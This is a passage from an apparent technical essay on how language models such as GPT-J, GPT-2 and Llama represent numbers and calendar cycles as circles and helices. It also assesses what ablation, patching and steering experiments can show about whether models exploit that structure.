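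If every other logit stayed the same, a rise of 7.21 in the right answer's logit would multiply its odds by about 1,350. But the measure ignores the other logits, so a patch that raised every logit equally would score well without changing any probability. In a separate experiment on GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that setting some neurons to their average activity raised the right answer's logit while reducing accuracy. They used accuracy as the measure in that experiment, but not when they replaced whole states.

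### Numbers left out and numbers out of order

To check whether the helix overfitted the data, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the remaining 20 per cent. Both the helix and the circles without the line still did better than principal components.

Unlike the basic replacement, this test fits the regression without GPT-J's states for the missing numbers. If 37 is missing, its artificial state comes from the formula and the states of other numbers, and it still works. The position of one number's state can therefore be predicted from the others', and this regularity extends to the part of the state that affects the answer. However, the numbers were missing only from the regression. All of them presumably appeared many times in GPT-J's training text, so the test does not show that the model itself can generalise to new numbers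 or new sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a related check without patching. They fitted a helix with the period-100 circle to all the numbers that do not end in 3, then located 3, 13, 23, ..., 93 in the space it defined. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 falling between 89 and 95. This is evidence that the numbers lie on a continuous curve, but it doesn't show how GPT-J uses that curve.

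For the other control, Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before the regression, so GPT-J's state for 17 might be labeled 64 and its state for 18 labeled 5. They then fitted a helix to this false order and patched in the results, which had no causal effect.

The shuffle changes only the labels in the regression and leaves GPT-J's own states in place. With eight useful functions and 100 numbers in random order, a regression captures on average about 8 per cent of the variation among the states. The resulting artificial states all lie fairly close to the average state, so they contain little information about which number GPT-J is meant to add. The control shows that the formula fits the true order and cannot be made to fit an arbitrary one. It does not show that addition would fail if GPT-J's states were arranged differently.

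The control also does not separate orders that preserve addition from orders that destroy it. For example, multiplying every number by 3 and keeping the last two digits preserves all addition modulo 100. But if we relabelled the numbers this way before fitting, the period-10 functions would repeat three times in every ten numbers instead of once, and the period-5 and period-100 functions would change in similar ways. Only the period-2 circle would still match GPT-J's states, so the helix would fit badly even though the new labels preserve addition as well as the old ones do.

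### A thermostat would pass the same tests

The thermostat, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's example of a detector, makes the limits of these experiments clearer. The curvature of its metal strip changes smoothly with temperature, so we could fit a formula to its shapes and run each of Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on the strip.

| Test | Thermostat | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fixing the strip in one shape stops it from controlling the temperature | Deleting the helix's directions ruins addition |
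| Replacement | Bending the strip to the formula's shape for 20 °C makes the furnace act as it would at 20 °C | Inserting the fitted state for 17 raises the answer for 17 + b |
| Held-out values | A formula fitted to other temperatures predicts a shape for 20 °C that works | A helix fitted to other numbers predicts a state for 17 that works |
| Shuffled labels | A formula fitted to shuffled temperatures gives useless shapes | A helix fitted to shuffled numbers gives useless states |

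The thermostat passes every test, but it does not exploit the similarity, because it would work just as well with the reordered strip. The tests alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses relations among its number states from one that responds to each state separately.

The interventions establish that the similarity lies in a part of the state that GPT-J uses. The helix could have been an unused by-product, like the periodic components that Fu and colleagues found in their LSTM. Showing that these states matter because they form a helix would need other evidence.

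### Building the helix for the sum

The obvious place to look for that evidence is where GPT-J combines the two numbers, since a thermostat has nothing comparable. GPT-J produces its answer at the equals sign, and Kantamneni and Tegmark extended their patching experiments to the state there. They modelled that state with helices for a, b and a + b. At some layers, the a + b helix alone, which uses nine functions, restored the answer better than 27 principal components did.

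They then traced which parts of GPT-J produce this state. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers) had 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching all 448. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the equals sign. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, pass the helix for a + b to the output, and the remaining four do some of both.

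The MLP layers do most of the work. Eleven of the 28 achieve 95 per cent of the effect of them all, and Kantamneni and Tegmark divide these into two groups at layer 19. Three findings suggest that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b:

- The helix for a + b describes the output of these layers better and better from layer 14 to layer 18, and then less well from layer 19.
- Most of their effect on the answer passes through later layers, whereas layers 19 to 27 affect the logits more directly.
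- The most important neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly respond to waves in a and b, while those in later layers respond more to waves in a + b.

Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the 4,587 neurons that matter most in GPT-J, 1 per cent of the total, and set every other neuron to its average value. The model still solved 80 per cent of the problems. They also modelled each important neuron's input as a sum of linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

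These results make it plausible that GPT-J turns two number helices into a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark take them as compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm, but acknowledge that they do not know how the key layers perform the conversion. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but could not isolate that calculation in the model. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which later traced the addition step in Llama to 28 neurons in one layer, criticizes earlier work, including theirs, for describing the geometry without showing how models compute with it.

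The gap matters because procedures other than the Clock could also produce a helix for a + b. A memorised table could take the states for 17 and 25 and return the state for 42, which may itself lie on a helix. Testing on unseen sums can rule out a simple table in small modular networks, but it is difficult here because sums of two-digit numbers are common in text and nobody controlled which ones GPT-J had read. To determine whether GPT-J uses the angles between states or looks up the result, researchers would have to examine how it converts the states for a and b into the state for a + b.

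### Mistakes of ten and the trouble with a straight line

GPT-J's mistakes provide some indirect evidence about how it uses the helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Misreading a helix would naturally produce such errors, because numbers 10 apart differ only in their positions on the period-100 circle and the line. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the model were looking up unrelated vectors.

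Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether GPT-J was failing to carry. If so, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, but they were not. They concluded that the errors more likely arise when GPT-J turns the helix for a + b into logits, which also peak at intervals of 10. Still, any method that handled the units separately from the tens could produce the same mistakes, whether or not it used circles. The error pattern makes it more likely that GPT-J's answers depend causally on the helix's relations, but doesn't demonstrate it.

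They also tried to explain why a model would use circles when positions along a straight line already add up correctly. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number states almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is perfect), then calculated how often adding two positions on this line would lead to the position closest to the right sum. For sums below 100, this succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. Small errors in position are enough to confuse neighbouring numbers, and the circles may help correct these errors.

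This calculation concerns a method that GPT-J apparently does not use, so we can't infer from it what happens when the similarity in GPT-J changes. But it does show that a standard measure of fit can predict success at addition poorly.

### Llama and the tasks where the helix does worse

The evidence is uneven across models. Fitted helices for a worked well in all three, and the helix did better than most of the alternatives in both Pythia and Llama. But the helix for a + b was a considerably worse model of Llama's state at the equals sign. In a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark say that their Llama results are weaker and that they think Llama probably combines several methods of addition. They suspect the difference comes from Llama's MLP layers, which can multiply two signals directly, unlike those of GPT-J and Pythia.

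Llama was also by far the most accurate of the three models, even though it matched the helix for a + b less closely. If the helix explained the differences between models, the causal-relevance criterion would lead us to expect the opposite. This comparison is not strong evidence against the criterion, because it is not an intervention and the models differ in many other ways. It does suggest that accurate addition need not depend on a state that closely follows this formula. Juan and colleagues found another difference between models. The most periodic directions accounted for 84 per cent of an intervention's effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23 per cent in Gemma4-12B-it.

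The helix also did worse on some tasks other than addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the replacement experiment with GPT-J on five more tasks, which gave these rises in the right answer's logit:

| Task | True state | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
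| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix performed worse than principal components on the division, multiplication and equation tasks, and no better than the polynomial on division. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that GPT-J's representations of numbers may contain additional structure that their formula leaves out. They are still confident that the model uses the helix for addition.

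The equation x − a = 0 deserves more attention than the paper gives it. To solve it, GPT-J only has to repeat a, which requires identifying the number but no arithmetic. The helix restores 68 per cent of the true state's effect on this task, compared with 86 per cent for addition and 95 per cent for subtraction. If the helix mattered only because it identifies the number, we might expect it to do as well on the equation as on addition. Principal components do almost equally well on both, restoring 71 per cent for the equation and 74 per cent for addition.

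This suggests that periodic structure has a special role in GPT-J's addition and subtraction, beyond identifying the number. No other result in the study comes closer to separating these two roles. But the tasks also differ in their prompts and in which later layers they involve, and each figure comes from the layer that gave the best result. Repeating a number may simply require details of its state that the helix omits.

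### The study against the four requirements

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how language models add. They were not testing a theory of representation, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing any of the four conditions for showing exploited similarity. But their experiments provide much of the evidence that language models use number helices, and we can compare the experiments with those conditions.

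| Requirement | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The degree of similarity changes, as measured from internal states | The helix disappears, but nobody measures the change in similarity | The fitted states largely preserve the similarity |
| Nothing else that affects success changes | Each number's identity disappears too, and there is no control of equal size | There are alternatives of equal size, but they also change how well each state identifies its number |
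| Success follows similarity by degrees | There are only two conditions, with the helix and without it | Partly, since the fitted helices have from one to four circles |
| The match with arithmetic matters, and not the vehicle alone | Untested | Untested, because the shuffled labels leave the model's states in place |

The series from one circle to four comes nearest to the gradual change that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require. With all four circles, the fitted states came close to the effect of GPT-J's own states. However, each added circle also makes the fitted state a closer copy of GPT-J's own, and a closer copy would work better even in a model that did not use the relations between its states. Kantamneni and Tegmark also chose the periods for the smaller helices by how well they worked, so they did not fix an order of similarity before seeing the results.

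To meet the fourth requirement, an experimenter would have to rearrange the model's own number states and leave the later layers unchanged. Better fitting cannot replace this intervention.

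## Filtering and steering number circles in language models

Because the circles in a language model preserve different relations among numbers, removing only those with certain periods should produce recognisable mistakes. For example, a model without its short-period circles should still get the approximate size of a sum right but get the units digit wrong.

### Long and short waves in GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. They first trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.74 per cent of unseen questions correctly.

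GPT-2 has a single token for each number from 0 to 520, so a Fourier transform can split its scores for those answers into waves. Zhou and colleagues classified waves with a period of 10.4 or less as high-frequency and longer ones as low-frequency. The periods that stand out in GPT-2's scores, about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, are all in the high-frequency group.

Their filter acts on the vector that an attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream. It replaces this vector with the nearest one that contributes none of the chosen waves to the scores. They filtered all the attention layers, all the MLP layers, or both.

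| Layers filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

GPT-2 evidently relies on its MLP layers for the long waves and mainly on its attention layers for the short waves. The MLP layers also provide a partial backup for the short waves. Removing short waves from the MLP layers alone lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it lowers accuracy by another 51 points if they have already been removed from the attention layers.

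Removing the 49 low-frequency waves from the MLP layers does much more damage than removing the 211 high-frequency ones, which has little effect. The number of waves removed therefore does not explain the damage.

### What the mistakes add

Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, GPT-2's wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the units digit was still right. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, its wrong answers were all less than 6 away from the correct answer, so their size was about right but the units digit was wrong.

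If the filter had lowered accuracy only by adding noise or erasing whatever distinguished the numbers, the errors would not cluster at exactly 10 or 50. If the wrong answers were random, only about one in ten would have the right units digit. General damage also cannot explain why one filter preserves the units digit and the other preserves the answer's size.

The periods explain both error patterns. The prominent short waves barely distinguish 108 from 98 or 118. On a wave of period 520 that peaks at 108, the scores for 107 and 109 are 0.9999 times the score for 108, so the long waves barely distinguish neighbouring numbers. The type of error therefore links a particular part of the structural similarity to a particular part of the model's success, which a single accuracy figure cannot do.

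Some of this result follows from the design of the filter. Zhou and colleagues defined the waves by their effect on the final scores, and each layer's output feeds almost directly into those scores. If the scores consist mainly of a few waves, removing the short ones is bound to blur the units digit. The result isn't entirely automatic, since an idealised memorised list would still give correct answers under either filter. But it is better evidence of how GPT-2 encodes its answers than of how it combines 15 with 93.

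Zhou and colleagues also compared networks that started with and without circles. GPT-2 XL trained on addition from random weights developed no prominent short waves. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its predictions were all within 2 of the right answer. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent when it started with number embeddings from a model already trained on text. Those embeddings contain circles along with whatever else the model had learned about numbers, so the circles alone may not explain the improvement.

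### Waves that a model cannot use

Fu and colleagues showed with an LSTM that a model cannot always use a prominent wave in its embeddings. They also proved that a simple linear classifier can recover a number's last digit only if the embeddings have components that repeat every ten numbers, but that these components do not guarantee success, however large they are.

Their proof uses embeddings that we can picture as positions on a line, where each number's position is A times its last digit plus B times its number of complete tens. If A is 1 and B is 0.001, then 17, 27 and 37 sit at 7.001, 7.002 and 7.003, well away from numbers with other last digits. If B is 1 instead, then 17, 26 and 35 all sit at 8, so the groups of numbers sharing a last digit overlap. The components that repeat every ten numbers are equally large in both cases, because B does not affect the distances between the groups'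 average positions.

Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random draw, preserving only how often each number occurs. The waves remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When they further trained two of their models on sums of 6-digit and 9-digit numbers, the one that had seen the original text learned markedly faster than the one that had seen random numbers. Usable structure therefore seems to matter for learning to add, although randomizing the numbers also removed everything else that text reveals about them.

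Their results also suggest why GPT-2 developed no circles when it learned addition from random weights. If every number is a single token, nothing in the task favours remainders. If the model instead splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, apart from carries. Networks trained on such sums developed usable circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. When the numbers were written in base 15, the usable periods were 3, 5 and 15.

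### Moving a day around its circle

Another way to test a circle is to move a point on it and see whether the model's answer changes to match. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* with days and months, which language models also arrange in circles. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Of 49 questions about days, Llama got 29 right and Mistral 31. Of 144 about months, Llama got 143 right and Mistral 125. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

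Engels and colleagues located the circle within the five main directions of variation among the models' states for the day or month. They moved the state to the ideal point for another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state did. Since the averaging had removed all other information about the day, two coordinates must have been enough to specify the starting day.

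They also tried points at many angles inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. In a separate test, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the state for Monday slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, however, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the state for a day around the circle at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output hardly changed near each of the seven days but changed quickly between them. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while equally large moves in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the state along the circle about as far as phrases about time did.

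These results favour seven separate states over a continuous circle, but they do not show that the states are detectors. Adding days needs only seven points, so a network could add their angles even if the spaces between them meant nothing. To find out whether a model does this, researchers need to examine the step where it combines the day with the number of days to add.

### Llama adds months in base 10

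*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, examines that step in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway round a circle of twelve months.

Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find at most 16 directions in the model's state that carry the month, the number of months to add, or the result. They tested the directions by swapping their contents between prompts and checking whether the answer changed as expected. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month and the number of months separately. After it, they could do this much less reliably, but they could swap the result. The same layer combined the inputs for days, hours and ordinary sums.

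They then moved the result from a question about months into an ordinary sum. When the question asked for the month six months after August, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The transferred sum appeared in either form in more than 60 per cent of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both correspond to March. The reverse transfer also worked. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February".

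The model's ordinary mistakes fit this account. On a circle, passing from December to January is no harder than passing from June to July. But Llama did much worse when the answer lay beyond the end of the cycle:

| Task | Accuracy without passing the end | Accuracy after passing the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Days | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

Questions that pass the end also tend to involve larger numbers, which may explain some of the difference. But even when Llama got a question about months wrong, moving its internal result into an ordinary sum often gave the correct total, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

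The circle of months matches addition modulo 12 very well, and moving a point on such a circle changes the answer, but Llama 3.1 8B apparently doesn't use that match to add. The circle seems to encode which month the model was given, and other structures do the arithmetic. A successful replacement experiment can therefore mislead us about which similarity a model exploits. However, Engels and colleagues tested an earlier version of Llama, and Mistral may work differently.

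The circle could have come from the model's training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such curves mathematically from how often words occur together, and finds that they agree well with the internal states of language models.

### Steering the sum

Llama has number circles at layer 18, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues located them using ordinary sums, then used them to steer answers about months, days and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting each circle to the angle for 6 should make the model answer "June" instead.

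The steered answers followed the target when averaged over all the prompts for a task. Because the circles came from ordinary addition, they could not have been fitted to the calendar questions, which makes this strong evidence that the tasks share them. But steering required points ten times as far from the centre as the model's own. Feucht and colleagues take this to suggest that the circles alone may not fully override later processing. Results for single prompts also varied, and steering largely failed on "three months after January". The evidence from days is weaker because the researchers counted Saturday as 0 on the grounds that this gave the most consistent results.

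They also identified 28 of the neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 per cent, that write mainly to the directions carrying the result. The table gives the model's accuracy after changes to these neurons. For the calendar tasks, it covers only questions that add no more than one full cycle.

| Task | No change | Only these 28 kept in the layer's MLP | These 28 set to zero | Signs of these 28 reversed |
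|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Days | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

Removing these 28 neurons did far more harm than removing all the others in the layer's MLP, so the damage doesn't come simply from disturbing the layer.

Reversing the signs is more revealing than deletion. It moves the neurons' combined contribution to the opposite side of each circle but keeps the contributions for different sums as far apart as before. Accuracy still fell further than after deletion, so later layers evidently need each sum in its proper place, and distinct states alone are not enough. However, a memorised list would also fail if its entries were swapped, so this does not show that the layers respond to relations among the places.

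Two of the 28 neurons have period 2, and together they indicate whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues silenced only these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as we would expect from losing that period. This error follows less automatically from the intervention than the errors in GPT-2 do, because the edit affected two neurons in one layer and many later layers could still process the result.

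### Circles or a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe arithmetic in language models without relying on circles. In their account, many neurons each follow a simple rule, or heuristic. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others are active when the first number is even or when the result leaves a certain remainder. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit their rule. For 226 − 68, the answer 158 gets the highest score because it fits more of the active rules, or fits them better, than any other number.

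The study covered four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. In Llama, the researchers selected the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation and matched 91 per cent of them to at least one rule. Silencing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applied, and did less harm on other problems. Silencing neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem did much more damage than silencing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

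Each of these neurons looks like a detector on its own, because we could describe it without mentioning a circle. The errors in GPT-2 fit this description too. Losing the neurons that respond to ranges would leave answers off by multiples of 10, and losing those that respond to remainders would make the units digit wrong. Error patterns can therefore show what information a component carries, but not whether that information is represented as a position on a circle or as a set of separate rules.

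Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts may describe some of the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues match a neuron to a rule if more than 60 per cent of the problems that activate it most fit the rule. This test ignores how strongly the neuron responds to other problems. A neuron whose activity follows a wave of period 10, with its peak at sums ending in 8, could be classed as a detector for that digit even though it would respond 81 per cent as strongly to sums ending in 7 or 9.

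The best reply to the detector reading is a result from Feucht and colleagues, who added up the outputs of their 28 neurons. The neurons fall into groups by period, and all the neurons in a group write to the same plane. Each adds a vector with a fixed direction and a length set by the neuron's activity. For four hours after 18:00, the vectors in the period-5 group add up to one that points roughly to the angle for 22, which is the same as the angle for 2. No single neuron produces this angle, because it depends on how the vectors' directions are related, which a list of separate detectors leaves out.

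Many of the neurons could also form the products the Clock requires. When the model answers questions about hours, 17 of the 28 multiply a signal that depends mainly on the starting hour by one that depends mainly on the number of hours to add.

The reply is weakest for period 2, where the circle has only two points and is hard to distinguish from a pair of detectors for odd and even. It is stronger for longer periods, because several neurons must work together to produce many different angles. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still describes arithmetic as a bag of heuristics, but adds that a neuron may take part in more than one heuristic. This weakens the contrast with circles, because a neuron that contributes to several answers is closer to one of many neurons that jointly produce an angle than to a single-purpose detector.

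Even if the neurons jointly produce a position on a circle, later layers might treat each position as a separate label. Steering does not rule this out, because it sets the circles to the exact angles for a chosen sum, and a model that looked up each sum separately would also respond to those angles. A better test would rotate each circle from its current position by the angle that corresponds to adding one, which is 36 degrees for the period-10 circle, and check whether the answer always rose by one. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how Llama converts its sum into a month, day or hour, so it is unclear whether that conversion uses the arrangement of the sums or treats each position separately.

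## What an ablation disturbs besides its target

Deleting a number circle removes any structural similarity it had to arithmetic, but it also puts the network into an unfamiliar state, erases the differences between numbers and may change what other components do. Under Woodward's conditions, the resulting failure is evidence about similarity only if the deletion affects success through similarity alone. Most of the other effects make the network look more dependent on its circle than it is, although compensation by other components makes it look less dependent.

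### States the network never produces

The points on a full number circle average to its centre, where there is no number. Deleting the circle from an embedding therefore moves every number to the centre, which gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training. They may then produce errors for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. The centre may be less unusual further into the network. A Pizza network, for example, averages two points, and the average of two opposite points is the centre.

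Replacing only one of a circle's two coordinates also creates unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this happens for points that fill a disc. Combining one coordinate from each of two points can give a result 1.41 radii from the centre. On the helix's period-10 circle, combining the cosine for 0 with the sine for 2 gives (1, 0.951), which is 1.38 radii from the centre, although the point for any single number lies at exactly 1.

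Such a departure can be harmless if later layers do not respond to the direction in which the state has moved, because their output stays the same. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which it misleads the experimenter. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network output "A". For one of the two kinds of B input, this new output comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. The experimenter could therefore wrongly conclude that the intervention had revealed how the network recognises class A.

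They also measured how far three common kinds of intervention moved states from their natural distribution, and all three moved them further than natural variation would explain. An intervention's success rate is a poor guide to how far it moves states. In a simulated task with ten classes, two methods of choosing a subspace changed the answer as intended 99.7 and 99.9 per cent of the time, but the first left states more than four times as far from the natural distribution as the second. The difference mattered when they applied a subspace to classes they had not used to find it. Across 30 such tests, the distance from natural states accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in success.

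So unnatural states call for caution but don't justify dismissing every intervention. Feucht and colleagues steered Llama using points ten times as far from the centre as the model's own, so their results call for some caution. The pattern of steered answers is still informative, because random damage would be unlikely to move answers towards the intended sum.

### The choice of replacement value

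Ablating a component means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resampling uses the component's output for a randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm these replacements can do: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information that may conflict with what the rest of the network is computing.

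To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. They compared the methods on the language model GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The table shows how much harm each method does when it ablates a typical component (an attention head or MLP layer), relative to the harm from optimal ablation.

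| Replacement | Harm relative to the best constant |
|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 |
| Output for a random input | 5.6 |
| Average output | 3.0 |
| Output for the same sentence with other names | 1.1 |
| Best constant | 1 |

The best constant contains no information about the particular sentence, so it deletes at least as much as the other methods do. Li and Janson therefore attribute the extra harm from zero, mean and random replacements to spoofing. The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. The ranking from zero ablation correlated at only 0.59 with the ranking from sentences with other names, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

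Whether a circle looks unnecessary or essential can depend on whether we zero it or resample it. In an idealised modular-addition network with Nanda's five key frequencies, if we set the circle for frequency 52 to zero in the final scores, the other four circles still rank the right answer first on every sum. If we instead set that circle to the point for another sum, it favours a wrong answer, and 56 of the 113 possible replacements make the network answer incorrectly.

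The frequency ablations also seem to do more than remove information. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the key frequencies from the output, the networks did worse than uniform guessing, which requires no information about the sum. The remaining output must have favoured wrong answers, so the loss beyond that of guessing should not count as extra evidence that the circles mattered.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a 2026 study of language models, suggests treating zero, mean and resampling ablation as different doses on one scale, with the size of each dose set by the data. On that view, a single ablation gives one point on a curve, and researchers who use different methods may be measuring different points. But the choice of method does not always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their main experiments with mean instead of zero ablation,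 and their conclusions held.

### What else the deleted part contains

Deleting a circle removes the information that distinguishes the numbers as well as their arrangement, even with the best replacement value. Separating the effects of these two losses would require an intervention that moves the numbers without merging them.

A component may also serve many tasks. Li and Subramani looked for the components that five language models relied on for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They first selected whole attention heads and MLP layers. Deleting a task's own components usually did more harm than deleting a random set of the same size and type. But with one selection method, deleting a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than deleting those selected for another task. With a second method, the difference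 was 5.4 points.

The selected components therefore mattered for addition but were not specific to it. Many were MLP layers selected for several tasks. When the researchers selected individual neurons instead, deleting the neurons selected for a task harmed that task far more than deleting those selected for another task. This makes the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied in Llama a more promising target than whole MLP layers, although a small set of neurons is not necessarily specific to addition.

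### Other components can compensate

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have trained it to work without them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after resampling individual attention heads in several models. The compensation was common in later layers but rarely restored the whole effect.

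Compensation can occur without a backup that detects the damage. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a later component may already oppose an earlier one in the intact model, and deleting the earlier one ends that opposition. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 1. Deleting the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, and the difference looks like repair.

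A network can also contain a backup that the ablation does not change. After a frequency ablation, the four remaining circles work as before, and their scores may be enough to produce the correct answer. GPT-2's MLP layers were a partial backup for its short waves.

Neither case shows that the deleted component was causally irrelevant. Under Woodward's definition, a component is causally relevant if intervening on it would change success in some background circumstances, so an experimenter can disable the backup and repeat the deletion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) follows this approach. It removes a chosen set of components, looks for others whose removal now does more harm than before, and tests whether they compensate for the loss. If deleting a circle has no effect, the same test is needed before we conclude that the network doesn't exploit it.

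### Waking a dormant pathway

Replacing part of a state can change the answer in the expected way through a route the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and gives a small example. A network receives a number x and stores it in three hidden units as (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it returns x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant because it is zero for every input.

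Suppose we run the network on 3 and patch in part of its state for 5, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 2 between the two runs. The patch spreads that difference over both units, so the state changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The third unit, which normally carries the number, still contains 3, so we would be wrong to conclude from the output that we have found where the network stores its number.

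Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on a task with two candidate names. They used training to find a single direction that would switch which name the model favoured, then measured how much each patch reduced the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's. A reduction of 100 per cent would make the two logits equal.

| Part replaced | Reduction in an MLP layer | Reduction in the residual stream |
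|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The part they cannot read | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP layer, replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right name, but replacing one direction removed nearly half its lead. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that could not influence the output. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same check. They think the residual-stream direction faithfully captures how the model stores the information, so they don't reject subspace patching in general. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute how common the illusion is.

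A learned direction can have too large an effect even without a fully dormant pathway. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied cases in which replacing part of a state changed the output more than replacing all of it. In one small language model, replacing a single learned direction changed the answer to a film-review question three times as much as switching to the other review. For small changes, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction.

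In their two-dimensional example, switching inputs moves the state by one unit along the first axis, and the output responds equally to both axes. Replacing the whole state has an effect of 1. Replacing it along a direction between the axes has an effect of up to 1.207, because this also moves the state along the second axis, where the inputs do not differ. When Tanyel and Ayvaz searched for a direction that matched the effect of replacing the whole state, rather than one that produced the largest effect, most of the excess disappeared.

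The helix fitted to GPT-J is less vulnerable to this problem, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted its weights to the model's states, not to the answers. For addition, it also had a smaller effect than the true state. But for telling odd from even, it had a slightly larger effect than the true state. We should not treat that excess as evidence that GPT-J relies especially heavily on the helix for this task unless we can explain it.

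### Swapping in the network's own values

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the value the same network produces for another input. It is a form of activation patching, and it avoids some of the damage caused by substituting zeros or averages. Researchers use it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm.

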